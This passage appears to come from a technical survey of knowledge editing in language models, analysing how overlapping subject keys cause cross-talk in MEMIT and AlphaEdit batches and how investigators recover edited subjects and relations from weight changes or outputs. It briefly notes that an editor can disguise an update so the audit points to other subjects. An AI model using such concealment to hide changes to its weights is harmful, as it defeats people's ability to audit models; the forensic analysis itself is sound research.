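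A name's position can have an even larger effect. In GPT-J, Yang and colleagues compared a subject's key averaged over random prefixes with its key when no text came before the name. The whitened product of the two keys normally averaged 12.78, but it was only 0.04 in a set of cases where the subject was almost always a single token at the start of the prompt. GPT-2 XL behaved similarly. In both models, the representations of first tokens become unusually concentrated in later layers. An investigator who computes keys from one-token names with no preceding text could therefore find different subjects more similar than they were during editing. Position does not explain the matches in layer 0 of GPT-J, because keys there do not depend on it.

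### Near-zero averages in the edited layers

Liu, Si and colleagues used raw cosines and newer models. With 200 samples from the S²RKE benchmark, the average cosine between different subjects was 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and about 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They edited layers 4 to 8 and took their main measurements at layer 8. The averages also stayed near zero in layers 7 to 11 (100 samples) and in layers 15 and 17 of the larger Qwen2.5-14B (200 pairs).

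They conclude that MEMIT does not need C to protect other subjects, because the subjects' keys are already nearly perpendicular. But a low average does not rule out individual pairs with similar keys, or dependence among three or more keys, so the averages are not enough to establish this conclusion.

They found such exceptions themselves. The raw cosine between the iPhone 11 and the iPhone 16 was around 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. They also give George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush, who share a surname, as an example of similar subjects. When they edited the model to state that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, it also connected the iPhone 11 with Musk. This happened with both MEMIT-Merge, which uses C, and their own method, which replaces C with the identity matrix.

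For the version without C, a raw cosine of 0.5 is enough to explain the error. If the two keys are equally long and their squared length is much greater than 1, the edit adds about half of the iPhone 16's residual to the layer's output for the iPhone 11. With MEMIT-Merge, the effect depends on the whitened similarity, which cannot be calculated from the raw cosine alone. The failure suggests that whitening did not separate these two subjects' keys well either, but later layers may also have contributed.

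These examples are too few to show how common close keys are among subjects of one type. No one yet seems to have measured keys at the edited layers for larger sets of people with the same surname or products in one series.

### How the results fit together

A large batch can contain many pairs of subjects with very similar keys even when the average similarity is near zero. In layer 0 of GPT-J, six of about 8,100 pairs of different subjects (0.07%) had the same key. These six pairs add 0.0007 to the average similarity, and a random sample of 200 pairs would probably include none of them. But a batch of 100 edits contains 4,950 pairs, so at the same rate about four pairs would have identical keys. A batch of 10,000 edits would have around 37,000 such pairs.

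This calculation shows that averages and extreme cases need not conflict. It does not estimate the rate for a real MEMIT batch, because the rate it uses comes from layer 0, where names with the same last token are hardest to distinguish. Nobody appears to have measured the corresponding rate for whitened keys in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J.

The choice of layer probably also explains why the raw measurements differ. Hu and colleagues found no clustering around 90 degrees in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, while Liu, Si and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.11, or about 84 degrees, near layer 8 of the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The last layer is mainly used to predict the next token, which may well give the keys of many subjects a large common component. This is a conjecture, and the two studies also used different subjects and prompts.

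How similar the keys appear also depends on how many comparisons are made. Yan and colleagues selected the closest positions from 80 million tokens, a method designed to find rare matches. Liu, Si and colleagues averaged over a few hundred comparisons, which describes a typical pair. An auditor who checks a long list of candidate names is doing something more like Yan and colleagues' search, because every additional name is another chance to find a key close to an edited one.

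### Similar names and changed answers

An experiment with a different editing method suggests that shared endings can make edits fail. *EngramEdit* (2026) edits embeddings that a model looks up by the n-grams (short sequences of tokens) at the end of the subject. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, 433 facts shared an n-gram with another fact. Of these, 48 (11%) failed, compared with one of the other 4,567.

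The comparison with MEMIT is loose. Facts that share an n-gram change the same stored embedding, whereas similar keys in an MLP interfere to varying degrees. Some of the 433 facts probably also shared a subject. In a random sample of 5,000 CounterFact records, about 160 facts should share their subject with another fact.

Similar spelling explains few of the errors in facts outside the batch. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) measured how similar the edited subject's name was to the names of related subjects whose answers changed. Very similar names had a higher error rate, but they were rare. Pairs that scored below 0.4 on a 0-to-1 similarity scale made up about 90% of all pairs and nearly 89% of the changed answers. Among related subjects at the same distance from the edited fact, name similarity did not reliably predict which answers would change.

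Names that look different can still have similar keys, as the matches in layer 5 show, so comparing keys may find connections that comparing spelling misses. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) follows this idea by using the cosine between two facts' internal representations to predict whether editing one will disturb the other. In GPT-J, Huang and colleagues found that facts meant to stay unchanged were disturbed more often when their keys had a higher raw cosine with the edited key. This held across five editing methods, but facts with similar keys may also be related in other ways that make them easier to disturb.

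## Shared directions and the number of usable dimensions

Comparing subject keys two at a time can miss the linear dependence that makes edits inseparable. Suppose k₁ and k₂ are perpendicular keys of length one, and a third edit has the key k₃ = (k₁ + k₂)/√2. The third key has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the others, so any two of the edits would be fairly easy to separate if they were the only ones. But the three keys are linearly dependent, since k₁ + k₂ − √2 k₃ = 0, so the weights determine none of the three residuals.

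Three keys with a cosine of 0.71 in every pair are more alike on average, yet they are linearly independent. In larger batches, keys can be dependent at much lower cosines, such as the 0.1 in the earlier example of 100 perpendicular keys. Pairwise cosines guarantee independence only if all of them are smaller than 1/(N − 1), which is about 0.01 for 100 edits. The averages of 0.04 and 0.11 that Liu, Si and colleagues measured are well above that, so they do not establish whether the keys are independent.

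### A test for the whole batch

When the N keys are scaled to length one, the cosines between all pairs form an N × N matrix S. For any list of weights c whose squares add up to 1, cᵀSc is the squared length of the weighted sum of these keys. The smallest eigenvalue of S, written μ, is the lowest value this squared length can take, and it is zero exactly when the keys are linearly dependent.

For two keys with a positive cosine ρ, μ is 1 − ρ. It is 0 for the three dependent keys above and 0.29 for the three keys whose pairwise cosines are all 0.71. Recovering the factor B from ΔW C can multiply errors by up to 1/√μ.

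The same test, applied to whitened keys, describes what MEMIT writes. If all whitened keys have squared length g, the smallest eigenvalue of the overlap matrix G is gμ. MEMIT then writes only gμ/(1 + gμ) of the hardest-to-write combination of residuals.

μ describes the worst case. A single pair of identical keys sets it to zero, even if the other 98 edits in a batch of 100 are easy to separate. It therefore makes sense to merge facts about the same subject into one column first. A score for each edit is also available. The squared distance of key i from the span of all the other keys is 1 divided by the i-th diagonal entry of S⁻¹, and an edit with a distance near 1 is safe whatever happens elsewhere in the batch.

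### What random keys would give

If N keys point in independent random directions in d dimensions, with N below d, then

μ ≈ (1 − √(N/d))².

This is the lower edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory. The table applies it to GPT-J's 16,384 dimensions and to two cases in which the keys use only some of them.

| Edits | Dimensions in use | μ | Largest growth of errors | Hardest combination delivered, g = 10 |
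|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16,384 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 16,384 | 0.57 | 1.3 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 16,384 | 0.05 | 4.6 | 32% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.47 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 100 | 200 | 0.09 | 3.4 | 46% |

With 10,000 random keys, the closest of the 50 million pairs would have a cosine of about 0.04. The hardest combination of edits would still be as difficult to recover as the difference between two edits whose keys have a cosine of 0.95. Most single edits would be easier to recover, because on average 39% of a key's squared length would lie outside the span of the others. The 4,096-dimensional residuals impose a separate limit on a batch of this size.

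### Effective dimension

Real keys do not spread evenly. The eigenvalues γ₁, γ₂, … of C give the average squared length of ordinary keys along each of its eigenvectors, and there are several ways to turn them into an effective number of dimensions. The participation ratio is

(γ₁ + γ₂ + …)² / (γ₁² + γ₂² + …).

The participation ratio equals the full dimension if all eigenvalues are the same and is close to 1 if a single one dominates. For independent keys of similar length, its inverse is roughly the average squared cosine between two keys. Another measure is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues after each is divided by their sum.

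There seem to be no published values for the layers that editors change. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) provides the nearest evidence by fitting a power law to the eigenvalues of MLP activations. The k-th largest eigenvalue falls as k^(−α), with α typically around 1.1 to 1.3 in models such as LLaMA. The next table shows what these exponents would imply for Llama-3-8B, where a key has 14,336 entries. The last row extends the random-key calculation to unequal eigenvalues.

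| Quantity | α = 1.1 | α = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 31 | 11 |
| Exponential of the entropy | 380 | 74 |
| Directions holding 90% of squared length | 2,800 | 375 |
| μ for 100 random keys | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The effective dimension can be anywhere from 11 to 2,800, depending on the definition and the exponent. The participation ratio is the least useful of these measures for attribution because it mostly reflects the few largest directions, so a value of 11 does not mean that 100 edits must be dependent. The values of μ in the last row match those of keys spread evenly over about 460 and 240 dimensions, because many weak directions still help to tell the keys apart.

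These figures come from a curve fitted to activations in general, and subject keys may behave differently. Nobody appears to have published μ for an actual batch of edits, with raw or whitened keys. Hu and colleagues measured whitened overlap only for pairs. Sun and colleagues assume that the keys in a batch are independent, but the success of their attack is only weak evidence for this, because a dependent key would still lie in the span that the attack searches. EMMET's experiments give more direct evidence about dependence, since G was often nearly singular, but two facts about one subject in the same batch would be enough to cause that. An editor could calculate μ with little computation, since it requires only the keys and the eigenvalues of an N by N table.

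### Features that many names share

Keys could use few dimensions because names share features, such as being a proper noun or a person's name. *SUIT* tests this idea by splitting each key into a part shared by many entities and a part specific to one.

To find the shared directions, Park, Kim and Jo computed the keys of 10,000 entities from PARAREL, a collection of facts derived from Wikidata. They made the keys the columns of a matrix and took its singular vectors in descending order of singular value until these accounted for 40% of the keys' total squared length in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 60% in GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The span of these vectors is the shared subspace, and everything perpendicular to it counts as specific to the entity.

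They then checked the split on Llama-3 with 5,000 entities from each of two editing datasets, CounterFact and zsRE. The variance between entities was 2.04 in the shared part and 5.27 in the specific part for CounterFact, and 1.33 and 5.94 for zsRE.

The procedure does not guarantee that the "shared" directions are the same for all entities. The largest singular vectors capture squared length, which is high along a direction if all keys have the same large component there, but also if their components differ greatly. The variances suggest a mixture of both. If the split of 40% to 60% also holds for the test entities, differences between entities account for at most 58% of the shared part's squared length in CounterFact and 34% in zsRE. The rest comes from a fixed vector common to all keys. The shared subspace also contains 28% of the variance between entities in CounterFact and 18% in zsRE,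 so it helps to distinguish them.

A fixed common vector raises the cosine of every pair of keys, but edits can still be told apart by the part specific to each key. If 40% of each key's squared length were a common vector and the rest were random, all cosines in a batch of 100 GPT-J edits would be about 0.4, and μ would fall only from 0.85 to about 0.51. Separation becomes difficult if the specific part is very short or also lies in few dimensions. Both seem possible in a batch of similarly named products, but this is a guess.

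The specific part of a key can apparently be quite short before editing suffers. In GPT-J, Park and colleagues varied the size of the shared subspace and removed it from the keys before computing the weight change. After 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, the model gave the requested answer in about 99% of cases, whether the removed directions held 10% or 90% of the squared length. The remaining weaker directions are evidently enough to address that many subjects. On Llama-3, removing too much reduced success.

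The shared subspace also affects how edits reach other subjects. For the first edited layer of Llama-3, the table gives the squared length of the response to a key's shared part divided by the squared length of the response to the whole key.

| Prompts | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited facts | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Paraphrases | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Neighbouring subjects | 0.68 | 0.81 |

These ratios suggest that an edit affects neighbouring subjects largely through the shared directions, but they are not exact shares, because the responses to the two parts of a key can reinforce or cancel each other. Cross-talk between edits in the same batch may also occur through these directions, but the study did not measure how the residuals for one edited key affect the response at another.

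### What whitening does to a shared feature

Whitening shrinks a feature according to how common it is in ordinary text. Let f be the average key of all tokens that have some feature, and let p be the fraction of tokens that have it. If C is the plain average of kkᵀ, then

fᵀC⁻¹f ≤ 1/p.

In GPT-J, an ordinary key has an average whitened squared length of 16,384. A feature found in one token out of 20 contributes at most 20 to this total, or about 0.1%. The limit is 6% for a feature found in one token out of 1,000, and 61% for one found in one out of 10,000. Whitening should therefore almost eliminate features shared by all names, while features of a small group, such as players of one sport, can remain. This fits the match between Michael Jordan and "Kobe" in layer 5 of Llama-2.

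It need not conflict with the ratio of 0.28 for MEMIT, which whitens the keys, because the shared subspace in *SUIT* also contains directions along which names differ, and MEMIT can use those to address an edit.

Which features count as rare also depends on the text used to estimate C. Verma and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the directions in which keys vary least for English are more than 75 degrees from those for distant languages such as Hindi. A covariance matrix estimated from English text may therefore leave in place features that all Hindi names share.

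Whitening is invertible, so it never makes independent keys dependent. But if two keys differ mainly along a direction in which ordinary keys vary a lot, whitening can bring them closer together and make their edits harder to separate. The keys (10, 5) and (−2, 5) in the earlier example were such a pair.

### What AlphaEdit's projection removes

*AlphaEdit* (2024) removes some directions completely and leaves the others unchanged. It builds the projection P from the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, the second-moment matrix of the preserved keys, and drops every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is not zero. In practice almost no eigenvalue is exactly zero, as *EvoEdit* (2025) points out, so the editor has to choose a threshold and drop only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed it.

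With the usual threshold, the projection removes few directions. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that only a few dozen directions exceeded the threshold in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and that P was close to the identity matrix. Across most of the settings they tried, switching off the projection barely changed edit success or the damage to neighbouring facts. They conclude that AlphaEdit protects other knowledge mainly by penalising large weight changes. Liu, Si and colleagues also consider the projection unnecessary, arguing that new keys already lie in the directions it would keep.

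A matrix close to the identity can still change the keys a lot, because it drops the directions in which ordinary keys are longest. Under the power law above, the 36 largest directions would contain between 53% and 75% of an ordinary key's squared length. Yang, Fu and colleagues compared P with the identity and measured editing scores, but neither shows how KᵀPK differs from KᵀK for the edited subjects.

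The ratios from *SUIT* show that P does not remove all of the subspace that names share. AlphaEdit's ratio was 0.46 for the edited facts, and it would have been zero if P had removed the whole subspace. One likely reason is that AlphaEdit takes its directions from ordinary text, while *SUIT* takes them from names.

Removing a common feature reduces cross-talk without making edits easier to recover from the weights. For example, two subjects might have the keys (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), where the first entry is a shared feature. Without a projection, AlphaEdit's formula gives each edit 0.725 of its own residual and 0.225 of the other. If P removes the first entry, the keys become perpendicular and the cross-talk disappears, but each edit gets only 0.5 of its own residual. The difference r₁ − r₂ is applied at half strength in both cases. A projection cannot lengthen any combination of keys,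 so it cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue of their matrix of inner products. The cosines between keys may fall only because the keys have become shorter.

The projection makes two edits harder to separate when their subjects' keys differ mainly in the directions it removes. The keys (3, 1) and (−3, 1) have a cosine of −0.8, so they are not similar by any raw measure. If P drops the first entry, both become (0, 1), and the two edits are as inseparable as two facts about one subject.

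It is unknown how often real subjects lose their differences in this way. When Yang, Fu and colleagues lowered the threshold so that P removed more directions, damage to neighbouring facts decreased, but the edits and their paraphrases succeeded much less often. The removed directions must have contained something the edits needed. This could be the differences between subjects or much of the length of every key, and the success rates are consistent with both explanations. Comparing the eigenvalues of KᵀPK for an edited batch at several thresholds would distinguish them, but no one seems to have done this.

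## Finding the edited subjects from a list of candidates

The strongest evidence that overlapping subject keys seldom stop an investigator from identifying the edited subjects comes from Sun and colleagues. They built a search called KSTER (key-space reconstruction, then entropy reduction) and ran it on batches of up to 100 edits. Using the weights from before and after the edit, it found 93% to 100% of the edited subjects in a list of 2,000 names. They did not try to determine how much of the weight change, ΔW, belongs to each edit.

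### How the search works

Because many different batches fit the same ΔW, KSTER uses the list of names to rule out mixtures of keys. For MEMIT it has five steps:

1. Take ΔW from the lowest edited layer and multiply it by C.
2. Read the number of edits, N, off the rank, and keep the N right singular vectors with non-zero singular values as the columns of a matrix V. These columns span the same space as the edited keys.
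3. Put each candidate name into a generic sentence, "The mother tongue of … is", run the original model on it, and read the key k at the last token of the name.
4. Compute the score ‖Vᵀk‖/‖k‖. This is the cosine of the angle between the key and the span, so it is 1 for a key inside the span and 0 for a key perpendicular to it.
5. Return the N candidates with the highest scores.

For a single ROME edit, the score is the absolute cosine between the candidate's key and the edited key. For AlphaEdit, the search skips the multiplication by C and applies the projection P to every candidate's key before scoring it.

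The investigator does not know which sentence the editor used, so the key from the generic sentence is only an approximation. Sun and colleagues rely on the observation that a name's key changes little from one sentence to another. Suppose the edited subject's keys in the editor's sentence and the generic one have a cosine of 0.9, which is typical of the values that Liu, Si and colleagues measured for different phrasings. The subject then scores at least 0.9, so its key is at most 26 degrees from the span. If the only edit were about the iPhone 16, the iPhone 11 would score about 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B, an angle of 60 degrees, so the search would still rank the iPhone 16 above it.

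### What the guarantee assumes

Sun and colleagues prove that the search returns exactly the edited subjects if C is invertible and three other conditions hold:

- The list contains every edited subject.
- The keys of the batch are linearly independent, and so are the residuals.
- There is an angular gap. Every unedited candidate's key, computed with the generic sentence, makes a larger angle with the span than every edited subject's key does, by at least some fixed amount.

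Assuming an angular gap comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the gap means that all edited subjects score higher than all others. Beyond this, the proof shows that ΔW and C are enough to recover the span exactly. The recall figures show whether real names leave a gap in practice.

The conditions fail for different kinds of overlap. The table follows from the algebra and assumes exact arithmetic.

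| Overlap | Condition that fails | Likely result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts about one subject | Independent keys | The right subject, but a count that is one edit too low |
| An edited key that is a combination of other edited keys | Independent keys | One name too few, so at least one edited subject is missing |
| Parallel residuals | Independent residuals | Low scores for edited subjects, and too few names |
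| An unedited key very close to an edited one | Angular gap | Possibly the unedited subject in place of an edited one |
| An unedited key in the span of several edited keys | Angular gap | Possibly the unedited subject in place of an edited one |
| Two edited subjects with similar but independent keys | None | Both subjects |

The last row limits what we can conclude from high recall. In the earlier two-edit example with a whitened cosine of 0.99, each subject's response contained 43% of the other's residual. Both keys still lie in the span, so the search would find both subjects. An investigator can therefore have a perfect list of the edited subjects and still be unable to tell which edit caused a change at either one.

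The search always returns N names, so if an edited subject is missing from the list, the highest-scoring unedited candidate takes its place, which in an audit would be a false accusation. The list also needs each name in the form the editor used, because an alternative name can have a quite different key. Yan and colleagues found that even swapping the two tokens of "Slovenia" reduced the whitened similarity to nearly the level of random keys.

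The angular gap concerns raw keys, because multiplying ΔW by C undoes the whitening. Yan and colleagues found the match between Michael Jordan and "Kobe" in whitened space, so it is only indirect evidence that the gap might fail. An investigator could run the same search in whitened space by multiplying ΔW by C^(1/2) instead of C. Sun and colleagues do not report a comparison of the two searches, and it is not obvious which would separate similar names better.

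### Recall in batches of 10, 50 and 100

The experiments used GPT-J, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each run, Sun and colleagues drew a batch at random from the first 2,000 records of CounterFact or zsRE, and the subjects of those 2,000 records formed the candidate list. Recall is the share of the edited subjects that appear among the N names returned. The table gives averages over five runs.

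| Model | Edits | CounterFact, MEMIT | CounterFact, AlphaEdit | zsRE, MEMIT | zsRE, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-J | 50 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
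| Qwen2.5 | 50 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Guessing would find 5% of the subjects in a batch of 100. For single ROME edits, recall was 1.00 for all three models and both datasets, although each figure is based on only five edits.

Recall hardly depends on the batch size in this range. Results were weakest for Qwen2.5 on CounterFact, where about six of 100 names were wrong. These results also varied most between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.07 for batches of 50, so some batches must have been harder than others. Sun and colleagues do not report which subjects the search missed, so it is unclear whether those subjects had close neighbours on the list, or keys that changed too much between the editor's sentence and the generic one.

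These figures also give some indirect evidence about how common identical keys are in the edited layers. Six of the roughly 8,100 pairs of different subjects in Hu and colleagues' data had identical keys in layer 0 of GPT-J. There are 190,000 ways to pair 100 edited subjects with 1,900 unedited candidates, so at that rate about 140 pairs would have identical keys. Many edited subjects would then share a key with an unedited candidate, no search of this kind could tell the two apart, and recall in GPT-J would probably be well below 0.95. Exact or nearly exact matches must therefore be much rarer in the lowest edited layer, which is layer 3 in MEMIT's standard settings.

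### Longer lists, other wordings and successive batches

Sun and colleagues started with a list of 2,000 names known to include every edited subject, then made the task harder by adding names from the film database IMDb, up to a total of ten million. Each batch contained 100 MEMIT edits.

| Dataset | Model | 2,000 names | 100,000 names | 10,000,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Llama-3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
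| CounterFact | Qwen2.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| CounterFact | GPT-J | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| zsRE | Llama-3 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| zsRE | Qwen2.5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| zsRE | GPT-J | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

This is the most impressive result. With Llama-3 and CounterFact, only about four of nearly ten million unedited names ranked in the top 100. A list that long must contain many people who share a surname with an edited person, so a shared ending can't usually be enough to put an unedited name that high. The test is weaker for the companies, places and products that CounterFact also covers, because a list of film credits adds few names that resemble theirs.

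The choice of generic sentence made little difference. Recall for batches of 100 stayed between 0.93 and 0.99 with five different sentences, including "We know that … is" and "…, who is". The second example puts the name at the start of the text, where Yang and colleagues found that one-token names have unusual keys. The effect does not show in the averages, perhaps because most names have several tokens. For subjects drawn at random, not knowing the prompt evidently seldom changes the ranking.

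The search also worked with rough estimates of C. The standard estimate used 100,000 samples from Wikipedia, but on Llama-3 with MEMIT, recall levelled off at around 100 samples, whether they came from Wikipedia, WikiText or the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. A sample is presumably a passage with many tokens, because if it were a single key, every row of ΔW C would be a combination of the same 100 sampled keys, whichever subjects the editor had changed. Ten samples were enough for AlphaEdit, which needs P instead of C. That seems plausible, because a small sample should reveal the few directions that P drops.

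Another experiment applied two to ten batches of 100 edits in succession and gave the search only the total weight change. For two MEMIT batches,

ΔW C = B₁K₁ᵀ + B₂K₂ᵀ,

so the rows lie in the combined span of both sets of keys. The keys in the lowest edited layer stay the same from batch to batch. Recall was between 0.94 and 1.00 for both methods and all three models, with up to 1,000 edited subjects. Sun and colleagues do not state the length of the list for these runs. If it still had 2,000 names, half of them would have been edited in the longest runs, and guessing would have given a recall of 0.5. The search also returns one combined list, which does not show which batch a subject was in.

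All of these figures are for an editor who is not trying to hide anything. Sun and colleagues also show that an editor can disguise an update so that its span points to other subjects while it keeps its effect on the edited keys.

### Attribution from outputs alone

Sun and colleagues also tested a simple method for an investigator who sees only the outputs from before and after the edit. They put each candidate's name into the generic sentence, computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, and picked the N subjects with the largest divergence. The divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. They used the same candidate lists as before.

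| Model | Edits | CounterFact, MEMIT | CounterFact, AlphaEdit | zsRE, MEMIT | zsRE, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3 | 100 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 | 100 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

On Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, the output method's recall fell steeply as the batch grew, while recall for the search through the weights stayed at 0.93 or above. The output method's recall fell much less on GPT-J. With a single ROME edit, the output method found the subject every time, except in one of five trials on Qwen2.5 with zsRE.

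Recall fell even though larger batches have a looser cutoff. An edited subject has to rank among the top 10 to count as found in a batch of 10, but only among the top 100 in a batch of 100. If edited and unedited subjects had kept the same typical scores, recall would have risen with the batch size, so the scores of the two groups must have moved closer together.

Sun and colleagues say that the output changes become entangled in larger batches. That sounds like cross-talk, but the experiment only suggests it, because they did not measure cross-talk or check whether the missed subjects had overlapping keys. There are also reasons to doubt that cross-talk between the edits is the main cause:

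- The method measures how much an output changed, not in what way. Cross-talk at an edited subject can make the change larger as well as smaller. Recall would suffer more directly if a larger batch also changed the outputs for unedited subjects, through similar keys or through general damage to the model.
- AlphaEdit did worse than MEMIT on Llama-3, even though Cao and colleagues found that its edits activate each other less. *SUIT* offers a possible reason. On Llama-3, AlphaEdit's response depended more than MEMIT's on directions that many names share, which could spread changes to unedited subjects.
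- GPT-J had the best recall from outputs, but on CounterFact its recall from the weights was lower than Llama-3's. If overlapping keys were the cause, one would expect the same model to do well on both tests. Something in the later layers probably matters too.

A more direct test would compute ΔWk for every candidate and check whether subjects with a large foreign share are the ones the output method misses. An even better test would vary the overlap within a batch while keeping the batch size fixed.

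The generic sentence is another weakness of the output method, because it is about a person's mother tongue when the edit may concern their employer. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tests the edited relation by using a paraphrase of the editor's prompt. It trains a classifier to detect whether a given answer comes from an edit, using the edited model's 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. The training set had 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. The study counted only edits that had succeeded on the paraphrase.

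The models were GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. When ROME edited one fact at a time, the classifier's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 89% and 96%. When MEMIT edited 1,000 facts in one batch, the scores were between 68% and 87%. The same classifier scored about 50% on unedited models. Interference within the batch could explain the difference between ROME and MEMIT, but so could the methods themselves, since ROME made the models more confident in the new answers and the classifier detects confidence. *Has this Fact been Edited?* lists the effect of the number of edits as unknown. The classifier also detects only whether a fact was edited. If one edit changes the answer about another subject, a positive result would not identify the edit responsible.

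### Recovering the relation

Because a key leaves out the relation when the name comes first, KSTER looks for the relation in the outputs. Sun and colleagues prepared a list of 1,000 prompts, including the true ones, and put each recovered subject into all of them. They ranked the prompts by

(H_before − H_after) / H_after,

where H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the model is unsure and near zero when it is certain. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The score strongly favours prompts where the edited model is almost certain. A fall in entropy from 4 to 1 scores 3, while a fall from 4 to 0.1 scores 39. Once the investigator has both the subject and the prompt, the original model supplies the old answer, which may be the information that the edit was meant to erase.

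The next table shows how often the true prompt was among the highest-ranked ones after 100 MEMIT edits.

| Model | CounterFact, first | CounterFact, top 20 | zsRE, first | zsRE, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the lower scores on zsRE to the more complex syntax of its questions. Ranking prompts by the edited model's entropy alone, without comparing it with the original model, was less accurate and put the true prompt first in 31% to 37% of CounterFact cases. Using a list of 10,000 prompts instead of 1,000 lowered the top-20 rate by one or two points on CounterFact. On zsRE, the rate fell by three or four points for GPT-J and Llama-3 and by 11 for Qwen2.5.

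Overlap between edits is probably not the main obstacle here. On CounterFact, the true prompt came first about as often in batches of 10 (35% to 57%) as in batches of 100. Even with a single ROME edit, where no other edit can interfere, it came first in only three of five trials on GPT-J and Llama-3 and one of five on Qwen2.5.

The failures fell into two groups. In one, the true prompt ranked between 6th and 100th. For the band Anaal Nathrakh, the edited prompt "that was created in" came 17th, behind prompts such as "The headquarters of … is in" and "… was developed in". Sun and colleagues conclude that the edit represents the band as something with a location, such as a company, rather than as a musical group. A simpler explanation may be enough. The edited layer adds the same vector at the band's name whatever the prompt, so any prompt whose answer is a place can produce the new answer.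 Some of these errors are also minor, since an auditor who learns that the edit changed where the band was "developed" knows nearly as much as one who recovers "created".

In the other group, the true prompt ranked between 700th and 1,000th out of 1,000. Sun and colleagues attribute this to edits that conflict with the statistics in C. In their explanation, the new answer becomes more probable, but the model does not settle on it, and entropy rises instead of falling. They did not test this by changing C. Entropy could also rise because the original model gave the old answer a very high probability, leaving entropy little room to fall.

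### Batches that the experiments did not cover

Sun and colleagues drew their batches at random from datasets whose subjects vary widely. A real update may well be more uniform, for example if a company removes its employees' phone numbers or corrects the specifications of one product line. Three kinds of batch would test the search harder.

When a batch edits several facts about one subject, the search should find the subject but undercount the edits. The outputs might then reveal several relations, but it would be hard to tell whether each came from its own edit, since one edit about Anaal Nathrakh changed the answers to several questions. The zsRE tests may have included a repeated subject. In batches of 10, recall was exactly 0.98 for all three models and both editing methods, which means one miss in 50. If the runs used the same batches, a subject that occurred twice but was counted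 once would produce this figure, but so would one difficult name.

An editor might change ten of the 20 phones in a product series. The unedited ten would be the hardest candidates to rule out, because each could resemble several edited keys at once. Suppose an unedited key has a cosine of 0.5 with each of the ten edited keys, which also have cosines of 0.5 with each other. Its score would be 0.67, compared with 0.5 for a single edit. If the edited subjects score around 0.9, that still leaves a gap, but more similar names would narrow it. The tests on the IMDb lists did not cover this case, because their edited subjects were not similar to each other.

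*Batches near the key dimension.* One hundred edits occupy 0.6% of the 16,384 dimensions of a GPT-J key, and the longest run of successive batches occupied 6%. With 10,000 edits, the rank would reach its maximum of 4,096. The search uses the rank as the number of edits, so it would return only 4,096 names, and recall could not exceed 41%. The scores of edited and unedited subjects would also be closer together. With perpendicular keys of equal length and random residuals, edited subjects would score about 0.64 and a random unedited key 0.50, which correspond to angles of 50 and 60 degrees from the span. With 100 edits, the angles are 0 and 86 degrees. A gap of ten degrees might be enough for random vectors, whose scores vary little, but the keys of real names vary much more.

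## Separating edits without the original weights

Sun and colleagues' search finds the number of edits and the span of their keys from ΔW. Without the original weights, an investigator has only the sum W′ = W + ΔW. Trained output matrices normally have full rank, so in GPT-J the rank of W′ is 4,096 whether the editor changed one fact, a thousand or none.

Without the original weights, algebra alone cannot rule out any batch of edits. An investigator can invent a batch, compute its weight change with MEMIT's formula and subtract it from W′, and the result is a matrix that could have been the original. In the lowest edited layer, the investigator can still compute C and the key k of any suspected subject, but can then obtain only W′k and cannot tell from that vector which part comes from ΔW.

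Any method for this setting therefore has to assume that an edit looks different from ordinary trained weights. The methods below for undoing edits assume that an edit is strong enough to appear among the largest singular values of W′.

### How strong an edit must be to show up

*The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) proves that adding a low-rank matrix to a large random one changes the largest singular values only if the singular values of the added matrix exceed an exact threshold.

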